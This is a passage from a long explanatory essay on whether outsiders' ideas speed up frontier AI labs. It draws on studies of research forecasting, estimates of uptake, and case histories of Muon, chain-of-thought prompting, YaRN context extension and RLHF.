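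The larger gains in the experiment mostly did add up, so improvements don't always overlap. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which measured the effects of many past innovations, also found that their combined benefit was smaller than the product of their separate benefits. For instance, if two changes each halve the computation a model needs, a model with both will usually still need more than a quarter of the original amount. Most of the total gain came from a handful of changes. Newcomers can compare their ideas only with public models, but a lab's model probably contains unpublished improvements that leave less for a new idea to add.

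Finally, a method can do what its inventor claims and still run too slowly to be useful. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image models. Muon won every main comparison in which both optimizers saw the same amount of data. In comparisons by training time, AdamW did better on the language models, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of that time. The paper used a basic version of Muon, and Wen, Hall and colleagues note that good engineering can cut the overhead of such methods to under 10 percent. But a lab will do that engineering only if it already expects the method to be worth the effort. Other slowdowns are harder to remove. In the 2021 Google tests, one change lowered the loss but made training almost 40 percent slower.

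### How well experts foresee results

Experienced researchers may not be able to tell a newcomer whether an idea is good just by reading it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) showed experts pairs of competing methods from published papers, with the results removed, and asked which method had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The 25 experts were specialists in language processing who had published an average of 18.6 papers each, and five of them judged each of the 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Even the most accurate experts on each topic, picked after the fact, were right only 60 percent of the time.

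With only 45 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 35 and 65 percent, so the result doesn't prove that experts have no foresight. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and both methods in a pair came from published work. Choosing between two serious proposals is harder than recognising that a beginner's proposal makes no sense, and experts may be much better at recognising bad proposals. But their performance suggests that an expert's interest in a newcomer's idea is only weak evidence that it will work.

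The same researchers trained a language model on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. The model was right on 64.4 percent of the experts' 45 pairs and on 77 percent of a full set of 1,585. It was also right on 63.6 percent of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which are more like a newcomer's, but that sample is too small to rule out luck. Without this training, leading models of the time did no better than chance, so a chatbot's opinion of an idea was worth little in 2025. Newer models may be more accurate, but a newcomer would need evidence of that before relying on one.

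Experts also find it hard to predict how well a single idea will turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, who each spent about 103 hours carrying out one idea. The ideas were all about ways to prompt language models. Experts had written 19 of them, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24. One group of reviewers rated the ideas beforehand, and another rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

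The reviewers scored effectiveness from 1 to 10. In the scoring after the experiments, a 3 meant that the method was mostly on par with existing ones, a 5 meant mixed results with small gains, and a 6 meant noticeable improvements on some tests. The experts' ideas averaged 4.8 both before and after the experiments, while the AI system's ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1.

The reviewers had almost no success in predicting which of the experts' ideas would do well, even though the average for those ideas hardly changed. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02 for the experts' ideas and 0.17 for the AI system's, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The samples were small, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

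This experiment is closer to a newcomer's situation than the re-tests of published work, because nobody had tried the ideas beforehand and discarded the failures. But trained researchers wrote the 19 human ideas, and prompting techniques take few resources to test and don't have to work in a large training run. On average, the human ideas still did slightly worse than "mixed results". The drop in the AI system's scores is a warning for newcomers who develop ideas with a chatbot, because reviewers had overrated the system's proposals.

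A convincing explanation doesn't guarantee that a method will work either. Supporters of Muon usually justify it by the geometry of its updates. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues replaced the numbers that supposedly carried this geometry with random noise, and the resulting optimizer performed just as well. If the standard explanation for a successful method can be wrong, then a method that fails can presumably have a convincing explanation too. Every change that failed in the re-tests had a rationale that persuaded its inventors to spend months on it.

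### From researchers' ideas to newcomers' ideas

Newcomers' ideas should usually succeed no more often than trained researchers' ideas, because researchers know more about what has already failed and can usually turn an idea into a definite procedure. Si and colleagues had to drop one idea from their experiment because it was so vague that the person carrying it out had to invent the method. Many newcomers' ideas would fail for the same reason before anyone tested them.

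The limit isn't strict, because some good ideas may have failed the re-tests only because the settings were unsuitable, and the re-tests concentrated on the Transformer, where thousands of people have already searched for improvements. A newcomer trained in another field may occasionally do better, but that is no reason to think newcomers' ideas succeed more often on average.

The gap between published and untested ideas is large, because inventors publish mainly what has worked for them. Suppose that an inventor's own small experiment gives a good result for 80 percent of the ideas that would work at scale and for 15 percent of those that wouldn't. A good result then multiplies the odds that an idea works by 80 ÷ 15, or about 5.3. To get back to the odds before the experiment, one divides by the same number:

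**Odds before testing = odds among published ideas ÷ 5.3**

In the Tencent re-test, 5 to 37 percent of published ideas worked, depending on the standard. From those figures, the formula gives a success rate of about 1 to 10 percent for the same kind of idea before anyone has tested it. The 80 and 15 percent in the formula are assumptions that nobody has measured. If inventors' experiments are less reliable than assumed, they filter out fewer bad ideas, and the success rate before testing is closer to the rate for published ideas.

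A newcomer's chances should be lower still, because newcomers lack experience and ideas that are new to the labs probably work less often than others. The idea also has to work at the scale of a frontier model, and the re-tests of design changes used models of at most 3 billion parameters. No study shows how much these factors lower the chances. The upper end of the range falls to 5 percent if a newcomer's idea is half as likely to work as a researcher's untested one, and the lower end falls to 0.1 percent if it is a tenth as likely.

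The best available estimate of P(works, given new) is therefore 0.1 to 5 percent for an idea specific enough to test, with about 1 percent as a reasonable starting point. A vague idea belongs at or below the bottom of that range, because its success would depend mostly on choices someone else still had to make. Only the success rate among published ideas was measured. The adjustment for inventors' own tests and the discount for newcomers are judgements, and other reasonable judgements could give a figure several times higher or lower.

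Better evidence would have to come from the labs, which know how many of their own employees' ideas fail. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies' public reports rarely record which design ideas they abandoned or why. It recommends judging a new design by training it at five levels of compute, then in a longer run with a billion parameters. It says that companies widely use the first step. Few newcomers could afford the whole procedure.

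A newcomer can still learn something from a small experiment. Under the same assumptions, a good result in a careful one would raise the estimated chance that the idea works at a frontier lab from 1 percent to about 5 percent. If the experiment were so lax that half of all bad ideas passed it, a good result would raise the estimate only to 1.6 percent.

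## Would a lab notice and use an idea from an unknown person?

A frontier lab is very unlikely to use an idea that an unknown person describes in an obscure post without results. People who disagree about how careful to be with capabilities ideas mostly accept this. They disagree about ideas that attract attention, because labs leave many promising ideas untried and public discussion might persuade them to try one sooner.

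Nobody has counted how often labs act on strangers' suggestions. The evidence is mainly arguments from people close to the field and statements by lab researchers about what slows their work down.

### Why labs ignore most ideas

In 2024, a writer on LessWrong urged people to keep nearly all ideas about AI private. A commenter replied that helping a lab is much harder than the writer assumed, because ideas are plentiful and the valuable thing is knowing which are correct. Researchers see too many high-level ideas to consider them all, the commenter wrote, so they learn to ignore any that lack strong experimental evidence or the support of a highly respected researcher. The commenter added that even someone who tries hard to persuade the field will usually fail without a reputation for being right, since everyone else is busy promoting their own approach.

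It is sensible for a lab to ignore strangers' ideas, even if it misses an occasional good one, because untested ideas rarely work. If about 1 percent of newcomers' ideas work, a lab that tested them at random would run about 100 experiments for each success, and most successes would be small gains. The lab's experts could probably discard the hopeless ideas by reading them, but the results of Wen, Si and colleagues suggest that the experts would struggle to rank the rest.

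An alignment researcher went further in a discussion of Millidge's criticism of secrecy, arguing that even someone who had correctly identified the next big change of approach in AI would probably do no harm by announcing it, because "random people make claims like that all the time and nobody listens". The researcher thought it might be different for a leader in the field speaking at a major conference, someone who controls research funding, an unusually compelling writer, or someone who publishes ready-to-run code that matches the best existing results.

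Both commenters were giving their impressions and could be missing some cases. A lab employee might read a suggestion on a forum, try it a year later and not remember where it came from. If the lab then kept the method secret, the person who suggested it would never find out.

The little that outsiders know about the labs' procedures also suggests that such cases are rare. In a LessWrong discussion titled *How do top AI labs vet architecture/algorithm changes?*, one respondent described a process in which a researcher starts with an intuition, runs small tests, discusses the idea with colleagues, and then has to convince more senior people that it is worth their time. The respondent had only a limited understanding of what happens inside the labs, but the description is consistent with how expensive large experiments are. An outsider's idea can get through a process like this only if an employee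 adopts it and argues for it.

That employee would also need some faith in the idea. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a correct idea can fail in an experiment because of a bug, so a researcher who always trusted the data would give up too early. Researchers keep debugging, he said, because they already believe that something like the idea has to work. An employee who tried a stranger's suggestion out of curiosity wouldn't have that belief, and would probably drop the idea after the first bad result.

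### Are labs short of ideas or of computing power?

In most of the available statements, lab researchers say they have more ideas than they can test. A lab in that position has less reason to look for suggestions from strangers than one that has run out of things to try.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. The company would then have 900 times as much mental labour, but the researchers guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast. Most said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power.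 Another listed many places to look for improvements, including model design, training data and optimizers, but said testing them would still take computing power.

If so much extra thinking would bring such a limited gain, one more suggestion from outside should add very little on average. However, the interviews took place in March 2024, and the interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks. Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, gave a similar account in another older interview, guessing that ten times as much computing power would make work on Gemini, Google's main family of models, about five times as fast.

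Computing power was still scarce in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described allocating graphics processors as "pain and suffering", and that the chips were scarce even inside Nvidia, which designs them. The same month, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several frontier labs feared they had spent too little on computing power, partly because customer demand had grown faster than they expected. Customers and researchers compete for many of the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, most of what AI labs spend on computing power goes to experiments.

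Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka, two well-known researchers outside the frontier labs, came to a similar conclusion on a podcast. According to Lyall's summary in *State of AI in 2026*, they said that clever ideas now spread too quickly to decide the race between AI companies, and that the winners have more computing power and carry out their plans better.

Sutskever disagreed. He told Patel that there were now more companies than ideas "by quite a bit", because the success of making models bigger had led everyone to do the same thing. He recalled someone answering the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything by asking why, if ideas are so cheap, no one was having any. He also thought researchers no longer need the largest computers to show that an idea works. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors, which he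 estimated would equal about two of today's.

Sutskever had a stake in the view that ideas matter more than computing power. His company had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Patel also pointed out, and Sutskever agreed, that the Transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people built on it because it kept working at larger and larger scales.

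The two accounts are compatible if labs have plenty of plausible ideas but few fundamentally new ones that work. Sutskever was talking about new ways of training models, while the researchers Forethought interviewed mostly mentioned adjustments to existing methods. The journalist Stephanie Palazzolo remarked in *Why Some Researchers at OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon Want to Change* that every AI researcher seems to have lots of ideas for fixing the field's major shortcomings. A newcomer's untested proposal would be one more plausible idea among many, and the lab would have no easy way to tell if it were one of the rare good ones.

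### Can discussion promote an idea that labs already have?

Mowshowitz thinks people often leave an idea alone until something draws their attention to it. This applies to known ideas as well as new ones, and one commenter on his post developed it into an argument for caution. The commenter assumed that someone at each lab has already had almost any capabilities idea an alignment researcher might think of. But that person may not help set the lab's research direction, and those who do may not believe in the idea enough to spend part of a limited research budget on it.

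Wide discussion could change that. A senior researcher might find one of the arguments convincing, or keep thinking about the idea until they found a workable version. Managers would also be less embarrassed if an idea they funded failed when everyone had been talking about it.

The commenter's example was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which became publicly available in September 2024. The commenter thought o1 was very simple and that all its core ideas were in circulation by 2022. Rumours of an early version, known as Q\*, appeared in November 2023, so a prototype took perhaps a year after that and a product about two. The commenter allowed that turmoil among OpenAI's leaders might have slowed the work, but noted that this doesn't explain why no other company built such a model first.

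The o1 case is good evidence that labs can leave a valuable idea undeveloped for a year or more, but weaker evidence that more discussion would have made them act sooner. People were discussing many other ideas in 2022, and the ones behind o1 stand out now because they worked. A lab that had acted on every idea under discussion that year would have spent most of its budget on failures.

Some of the delay was also engineering work, which discussion does little to shorten. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* summarises an interview with Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research. It describes the step from o1-preview to o3, which added tool use to the model's reasoning, as an obvious improvement that took months to implement. Public enthusiasm could have sped up o1, if at all, mainly in the first year, before OpenAI had a prototype.

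A lab with a full queue also has to postpone something else when it moves an idea up. Suppose the next experiment in the queue has a 10 percent chance of success and the idea people are discussing has a 1 percent chance. If either success would be worth the same, testing that idea first slows the lab's research on average. Discussion speeds up a lab's research only when it leads the lab to better ideas than the lab would have chosen itself.

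How likely that is depends on how well labs already choose what to work on. Forethought's interviewers asked the five researchers how much faster a project would go if the company divided staff and computing power better among its teams. One said 5 percent, one said 20 percent, and another said it wouldn't matter very much. A fourth thought the gain would be substantial, and the fifth guessed 10 to 100 times as fast, but stressed how uncertain this was. If the fifth researcher is right, labs are neglecting some very valuable work, and a public discussion that happened to identify it could matter a great deal.

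Attention to an idea has redirected the industry before. Sutskever told Patel that the word "scaling" was powerful because it made clear what to do, and that companies liked it because making models bigger was a low-risk way to invest. But the word caught on together with GPT-3 and measurements showing how reliably larger models improved, so this example doesn't show that discussion can move budgets without evidence.

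Mowshowitz drew a similar lesson from the 2010s. He thought the people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made a mistake by warning loudly about AI while keeping their technical ideas secret, even when secrecy had serious drawbacks. In his view, those ideas probably didn't matter much in the long run, but the warnings attracted a lot of interest to AI. This is one person's reading, but it suggests that a general message with a large audience can have more effect than a specific idea with a small one.

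The commenter's argument doesn't fully support their conclusion that people should always avoid discussing possible capabilities insights. By that argument, an idea has to be "the talk of the town" before managers feel safer backing it, and a post that a few dozen people read won't have that effect. For such a post, the commenter's reasoning leads to the same conclusion as the view that nobody listens to unknown people. The two views differ on an idea that becomes popular before anyone has shown that it works. If the commenter is right, popularity alone will win it some of a lab's research budget. If the other view is right, labs will keep ignoring it until there are results. No public evidence settles this, although the scaling example slightly favours the view that labs wait for results.

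### What makes uptake more likely

The chance of uptake can be split into three steps. For an idea that is new to the lab and would work:

**P(uptake) = P(noticed) × P(tested, given noticed) × P(used, given tested)**

Nobody has measured these terms. The guesses below show how much the result can change with the way someone discloses an idea.

| How the idea reaches the public | Noticed | Tested, if noticed | Used, if tested | Uptake |
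|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suggestion without results in an obscure post | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Measured results and working code from an unknown person | 30% | 20% | 50% | 3% |
| The same results and code, promoted by a respected researcher | 90% | 60% | 50% | 27% |

The first figure could easily be ten times too high or too low. The rows differ mainly in the chance that a lab tests the idea. Somebody at a lab may well read an obscure post, since reading takes a minute, but testing the idea uses time and computing power that could go to a colleague's proposal. The last step is the same in every row because the author's reputation matters much less once the lab has its own results. Even then, a lab may reject a method that works, for example because it would be too much trouble to fit into the existing code.

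Measured results help because they give labs evidence about whether the idea works, which a proposal alone can't. But lab researchers know how often small tests mislead, so a result from a few short runs against a poorly tuned standard method won't impress them. Working code saves researchers days of programming and removes any doubt about what the author meant.

A respected endorser makes people more willing to believe an idea and brings it to a larger audience. Sutskever seems to expect rivals to pay attention to his ideas. When Patel asked him how models might learn as efficiently as people, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". If he had described one of those ideas without any results, other labs would probably have tried it because of his record, but they would be much less likely to test the same idea from a newcomer.

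Telling someone at a lab about an idea privately can get it used more readily than posting it publicly. A newcomer who tells a friend at a frontier lab reaches only one person, but that friend can run a small test or recommend the idea to colleagues who trust their judgement. A clear explanation also helps, particularly when specialists have overlooked an idea because it sounds confusing or implausible at first.

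Another company's success is more persuasive than any of these. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, one commentator predicted that Google would catch up, because OpenAI had just shown that the approach worked at scale. Sutskever told Patel that such a release shows rivals that something different is possible, but not how to build it, and that they then try to work that out. An outsider's idea can therefore reach the frontier labs indirectly, after a smaller company has made it work.

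Smaller companies may also be more willing to be the first to try an unproven idea. Epoch AI suggests that companies with little computing power have more reason to try risky methods that could save a lot of it, while frontier labs may prefer proven recipes because a failed training run costs them many times more. Its examples of innovations from such companies include two methods from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's own researchers came up with them, so they are little evidence of whether smaller companies listen to strangers.

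AI systems are probably making it easier to get an unknown person's idea tested. The researchers Forethought interviewed said the time needed to write code usually limits small experiments, and AI agents now do much of that work. A lab could have agents read public forums and run a small test of every specific suggestion, so the author's reputation would hardly matter at that stage. Newcomers can use the same kind of agents to turn a vague idea into working code with measured results. But as more people do this, it becomes harder for any one of them to get a lab's attention. Ideas that pass a small test would still have to compete for the computing power needed for a large one.

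## Which ideas from outsiders have frontier labs adopted?

Large AI developers have adopted at least a few important ideas from people they did not employ. The best-documented recent example is Muon, the optimizer that did comparatively well in the re-tests of published methods. Players of a text game were among the first to get better answers from a language model by making it work in steps, and hobbyists found low-compute ways to make models handle longer texts. All of these people tested their ideas before the ideas spread. In two of the cases, a lab seems to have come up with much the same idea independently.

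### Muon

The optimizer Muon came out of a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Keller Jordan based the contest on simple public training code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to the record table in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's public code repository, the starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes, and Jordan reduced it to 31.4 minutes in June, partly by tuning the learning rate. On 4 October, he and Jeremy Bernstein, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used Muon to cut it to 24.9 minutes.

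Jordan was an outsider at the time but not a newcomer. He had published research on how neural networks train, worked at Hive AI, and set speed records on an image-recognition task.

A language model keeps most of its parameters in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. AdamW adjusts every number in the grid separately. Muon treats the grid as a whole. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and in the updates that older optimizers produce, a few directions are usually far stronger than the rest. Muon keeps the directions and makes their strengths roughly equal:

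**M = U S Vᵀ, and the update is U Vᵀ**

M is a running total of recent gradients (the adjustments computed from each batch of data) in which older ones count for less. U and V hold the directions in M, and S holds their strengths, which Muon discards. Jordan guessed that the weak directions matter for learning even though they contribute little to ordinary updates. But the experiment with random noise by Shumaylov and colleagues casts doubt on explanations of this kind.

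Splitting a matrix exactly takes too long to do at every training step. Muon instead applies a short formula to the matrix several times, which has the same effect as applying this one to each strength *s*:

**f(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵**

After one pass, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 and a strength of 1 becomes 0.70. After a second pass, they are 0.99 and 1.11. Two directions whose strengths differed by a factor of ten are now nearly equal, and Muon uses five passes.

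Several people had developed similar methods earlier. David Carlson and colleagues equalised updates in this way in 2015 for an older kind of network. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried it again in 2022, but a well-tuned standard method beat it in their best experiment, which may be why the paper drew little attention. Shampoo, an optimizer that Google researchers published in 2018, produces the same update with part of it removed. Bernstein and his colleague Laker Newhouse had pointed this out in 2024 and suggested the fast approximate calculation. Jordan's version combined that calculation with a change in the order of two steps.

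A newcomer who thought of equalising updates in 2023 could have found the 2022 paper, correctly concluded that the idea was known, and wrongly concluded that it didn't work. But the idea alone would not have been very useful, since other people had already had it and lacked a version that beat the alternatives.

Jordan described Muon in a blog post in December 2024, with code and logs that anyone could check, and never wrote a conventional paper on it. By then seven researchers had set 12 more speed records, all using Muon. These records were better evidence than most papers offer. AdamW takes less time per step, so anyone who could have tuned it to make as much progress per step as Muon would have set a record by switching back. In a larger test, Muon trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to a given level of performance in 10 hours, compared with 13.3 for AdamW. Yuchen Jin ran the larger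 experiments and supplied most of the computing time. Jordan left open whether Muon would work for models of more than 20 billion parameters and whether its calculations could be spread over a large cluster of chips.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, answered much of this within three months. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that Muon's advantage shrank in larger models trained on more data. They traced this to parameters that kept growing during training, and fixed it by adding weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero at every step.

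The other change was to the size of Muon's updates. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical size of a number in the update is 1/√max(A, B), or about 0.031 when the longer side is 1,024 and 0.008 when it is 16,384. The largest matrices in a big model therefore learned too slowly. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which brings the typical size to 0.2 for every matrix. AdamW's updates are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, so a company could switch to Muon and keep the settings it had already tuned. Other people working in public proposed similar fixes at about the same time. Liu and colleagues estimated that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's computation for the same performance, a larger gain than other groups found in later re-tests. They then used Muon to train a model of 16 billion parameters.

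Moonshot was also lucky. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success with Muon partly to how two common software packages then divided an optimizer's data among chips. That method happened to suit Muon, and newer releases of the packages have dropped it. Moonshot's models also consisted mostly of small matrices, which kept Muon's extra calculations manageable. A company with a different model design might have tried the same idea at the same time and given up on it.

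Other developers soon adopted Muon. *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (2025) reports that many people at first doubted it would work in commercial models, but that less than a year later it was becoming the industry's default. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists GLM-5, another leading Chinese model, among those trained with it. DeepSeek used it to train most of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits it with faster and more stable training. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Muon matched or beat AdamW in models of 30 and 72 billion parameters. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, now includes Muon, with a choice of Jordan's or Moonshot's method for scaling the updates.

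Whether this counts as adoption by a frontier lab depends on how one defines a frontier lab. DeepSeek estimated that its own model was 3 to 6 months behind the best closed models. Jordan now works at OpenAI, but it is not publicly known whether the company trains its main models with Muon. Either way, a lab can get an outsider's ideas, including unpublished ones, by hiring him.

Outsiders also continued to improve Muon. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) describes how Robert Gower, who studies optimization at the institute, recruited David Persson and the doctoral student Noah Amsel to find the best possible version of the repeated formula. Their method, Polar Express, uses different coefficients at each pass. Amsel said that Microsoft Research and some frontier-scale models use it. Persson was trained in classical numerical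 analysis and said he had not realised he could contribute to machine learning until Gower approached him. He is the closest to a newcomer in the documented history of Muon, but he was an expert in the mathematics the problem required, and Gower, who knew the field, had chosen the problem for him.

It is hard to say how much sooner Muon arrived because Jordan published it. The earlier papers show that others had been close to it for years, and Bernstein had been posting theory about a closely related method for months, although Amsel said Muon came from thinking about the problem in a way "that no one thought to do before". Someone else would probably have produced a winning version within a year or two, but it could have taken longer, given that the 2022 paper was neglected.

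### Step-by-step prompting

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story as the player types. In mid-2020 its paying players got a version that ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model, which few other people could use. Some players, posting anonymously on the web forum 4chan, noticed that the model often failed at arithmetic when they asked for the answer outright, but did better if they had a character in the story work through the problem one step at a time.

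The trick works because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word or word fragment it produces. If it has to give the product of 17 and 24 immediately, it must do all the work at once. If it first writes that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, each step is easy, and it can read those results back and add them to get 408.

Other outsiders wrote up the same discovery. In July 2020, Zachary Robertson described something similar in the LessWrong post *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*. In a February 2021 paper, the researchers Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell discussed prompts that tell a model to split a problem into steps.

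Google's paper came out in January 2022, about a year and a half after the players' discovery. Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples before a question for the model to imitate, and called the method chain-of-thought prompting. In the paper's final version, this raised the score of PaLM, then Google's largest language model, from 18 to 57 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google showed that the worked examples weren't necessary. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's score from 18 to 79 percent on a set of arithmetic problems.

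No public evidence shows that Google got the idea from the players, though a Google researcher may have seen one of the early posts or heard about the trick from someone who had. Wei and colleagues traced it to earlier work in machine learning, including a 2017 paper in which DeepMind trained a model to write out its reasoning for algebra questions. In 2021, OpenAI trained models on written solutions to school mathematics problems, and another Google team taught a model to record intermediate results on a "scratchpad". Because so many groups were already close to the method, the players probably sped up its development very little, if at all.

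Amateurs were unusually well placed to discover chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues found that it helped only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. A careful academic who tested it on a small model in 2020 would have rejected it. The players had access to one of the largest models for the price of a game subscription, and they could see within seconds whether an answer was right.

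The method began as a way to prompt models and later became a way to train them. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, which has a model write out its reasoning for many problems and trains it further on the attempts that reached the right answer. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) to train o1 to reason at length before replying. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a detailed account of how to train a comparable model, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes such reasoning models as a new paradigm.

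A LessWrong member discussing whether to release AI tools cited o1 as an example of how someone playing around can set off a large advance years later. The four years between the players' discovery and o1 weaken the example. The new part of o1 was a way to train the behaviour at scale on problems with checkable answers, and that required a lab's engineers and computers.

### Longer context

A model's context length is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Meta released its first LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, and they soon leaked. Their context length was 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was too short for long stories and conversations, so hobbyists who ran the models at home wanted a longer one.

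LLaMA keeps track of word order with rotary position embeddings, which turn the numbers representing each token by an angle that grows with its position. Past position 2,048 the angles reach combinations that the model never met in training, and its output falls apart. In June 2023 a hobbyist who went by the name kaiokendev, and who had been training a version of LLaMA for role-play, tried squeezing the positions of a longer text into the familiar range:

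**new position = old position × (original length ÷ new length)**

Extending the context from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens meant multiplying every position by a quarter, so that position 8,000 became position 2,000. The change took about two lines of code, and the model could use the longer context after a little further training.

Within days, on 27 June, Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta published the same method under the name position interpolation. They had tested it on LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters, extending the context window to 32,768 tokens with at most 1,000 steps of further training. They also explained mathematically why squeezing positions is safer than running past the range seen in training. Their paper says they learned of kaiokendev's post just before they released it. They could not have done that much work in a week, so they discovered the method independently.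 Image recognition researchers were already stretching position information in a similar way to handle larger pictures.

The hobbyists then went further than Meta's paper. Squeezing every position equally blurs the difference between neighbouring words. At the end of June Bowen Peng, posting on Reddit as bloc97, proposed changing the rotation speeds instead. In his version, the fastest rotations, which distinguish neighbouring words, stay almost the same, and only the slowest are slowed by the full amount. He posted code and measurements showing that LLaMA could then read longer texts without further training. Peng and three collaborators developed this into a method called YaRN and published a paper on it at the end of August.

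Large developers used that work. In 2024, DeepSeek used YaRN to extend its V3 model's context window from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. OpenAI also used YaRN in gpt-oss, its pair of open models released in August 2025, and cited the paper. This is the clearest case on record of a frontier lab using a method that began as a hobbyist's post. YaRN's benefit may not last, though. DeepSeek trained its V4 models to handle a million tokens and credits redesigned attention layers with keeping the required compute manageable.

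Peng already had experience, having written Anime4K, a popular program for sharpening animated video. Rotary embeddings themselves came from another experienced outsider, Jianlin Su, who was working at a small company in Shenzhen when he described them on his personal blog and in a paper in 2021. The volunteer research group EleutherAI tested and promoted them, and Google and Meta adopted them within two years. Su later joined Moonshot and helped write its paper on Muon.

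### Has alignment research produced such ideas?

The newcomers who worry most about sharing ideas are usually interested in alignment, so it matters whether alignment research has accidentally helped the labs. A 2024 LessWrong post urged people to keep nearly all ideas about AI private. A commenter who replied at length thought that "very few (if not zero)" capabilities insights had come from alignment work, and argued that we should expect research to advance its intended goal more than a related one.

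The respondent also anticipated several objections. The alignment field is small, so a short list of examples might only reflect its size. Valuable insights are very unevenly distributed, so a record without any might not rule out a serious risk. People who know of examples may keep them quiet for fear of drawing attention to them, which would make the record understate how many exist. The respondent suggested that someone with such examples could show them to a trusted third party, who would confirm that they exist without giving details.

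The most obvious candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version in 2017 as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method and released it that November.

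A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote in *alignment and capabilities* that RLHF had begun as an alignment strategy but also seemed to have improved capabilities significantly. A respondent said the dispute depends partly on definitions, because if a capability is anything that makes an AI system more useful to a company, all alignment research is capabilities research, though only a very small part of it. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* is more favourable to the overlap and encourages researchers to look for projects that advance both.

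People in the field disagree about whether RLHF did harm by speeding up AI progress. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* summarises the debate. Andrea Miotti argued that research of this kind makes humanity less safe on balance. A common version of the argument is that RLHF made chatbots good enough to sell, which attracted money and competitors. Christiano replied that simpler methods, such as training a model on examples of good answers, would have worked nearly as well, and that holding RLHF back would mostly have led to faster progress later.

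Christiano also offered a rough model of the whole field's side effects. Let A be safety researchers' share of all AI researchers, B the amount they speed up capabilities compared with working on them directly, and C the harm of a month's faster capabilities compared with the good of a month's faster safety work:

**Harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C**

Christiano guessed 1 to 10 percent for A, 10 percent for B and 10 for C, which puts the harm at 1 to 10 percent of the benefit. He acknowledged that these were guesses, and an average for the field is a poor guide to its most consequential project. If RLHF is the exception, B was far above 10 percent for that work. Labs may also have found it easier to train reasoning models like o1 because they had already built the software to run reinforcement learning on language models, an effect that was hard to foresee in early 2023.

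RLHF is poor evidence about what happens when an outsider shares an idea, because the people who developed it worked at the labs. Outsiders did improve it later. In 2023, experienced academics at Stanford published a paper, with experiments, on direct preference optimization, which gets a similar result without a separate reward model. Meta used it to train Llama 3.

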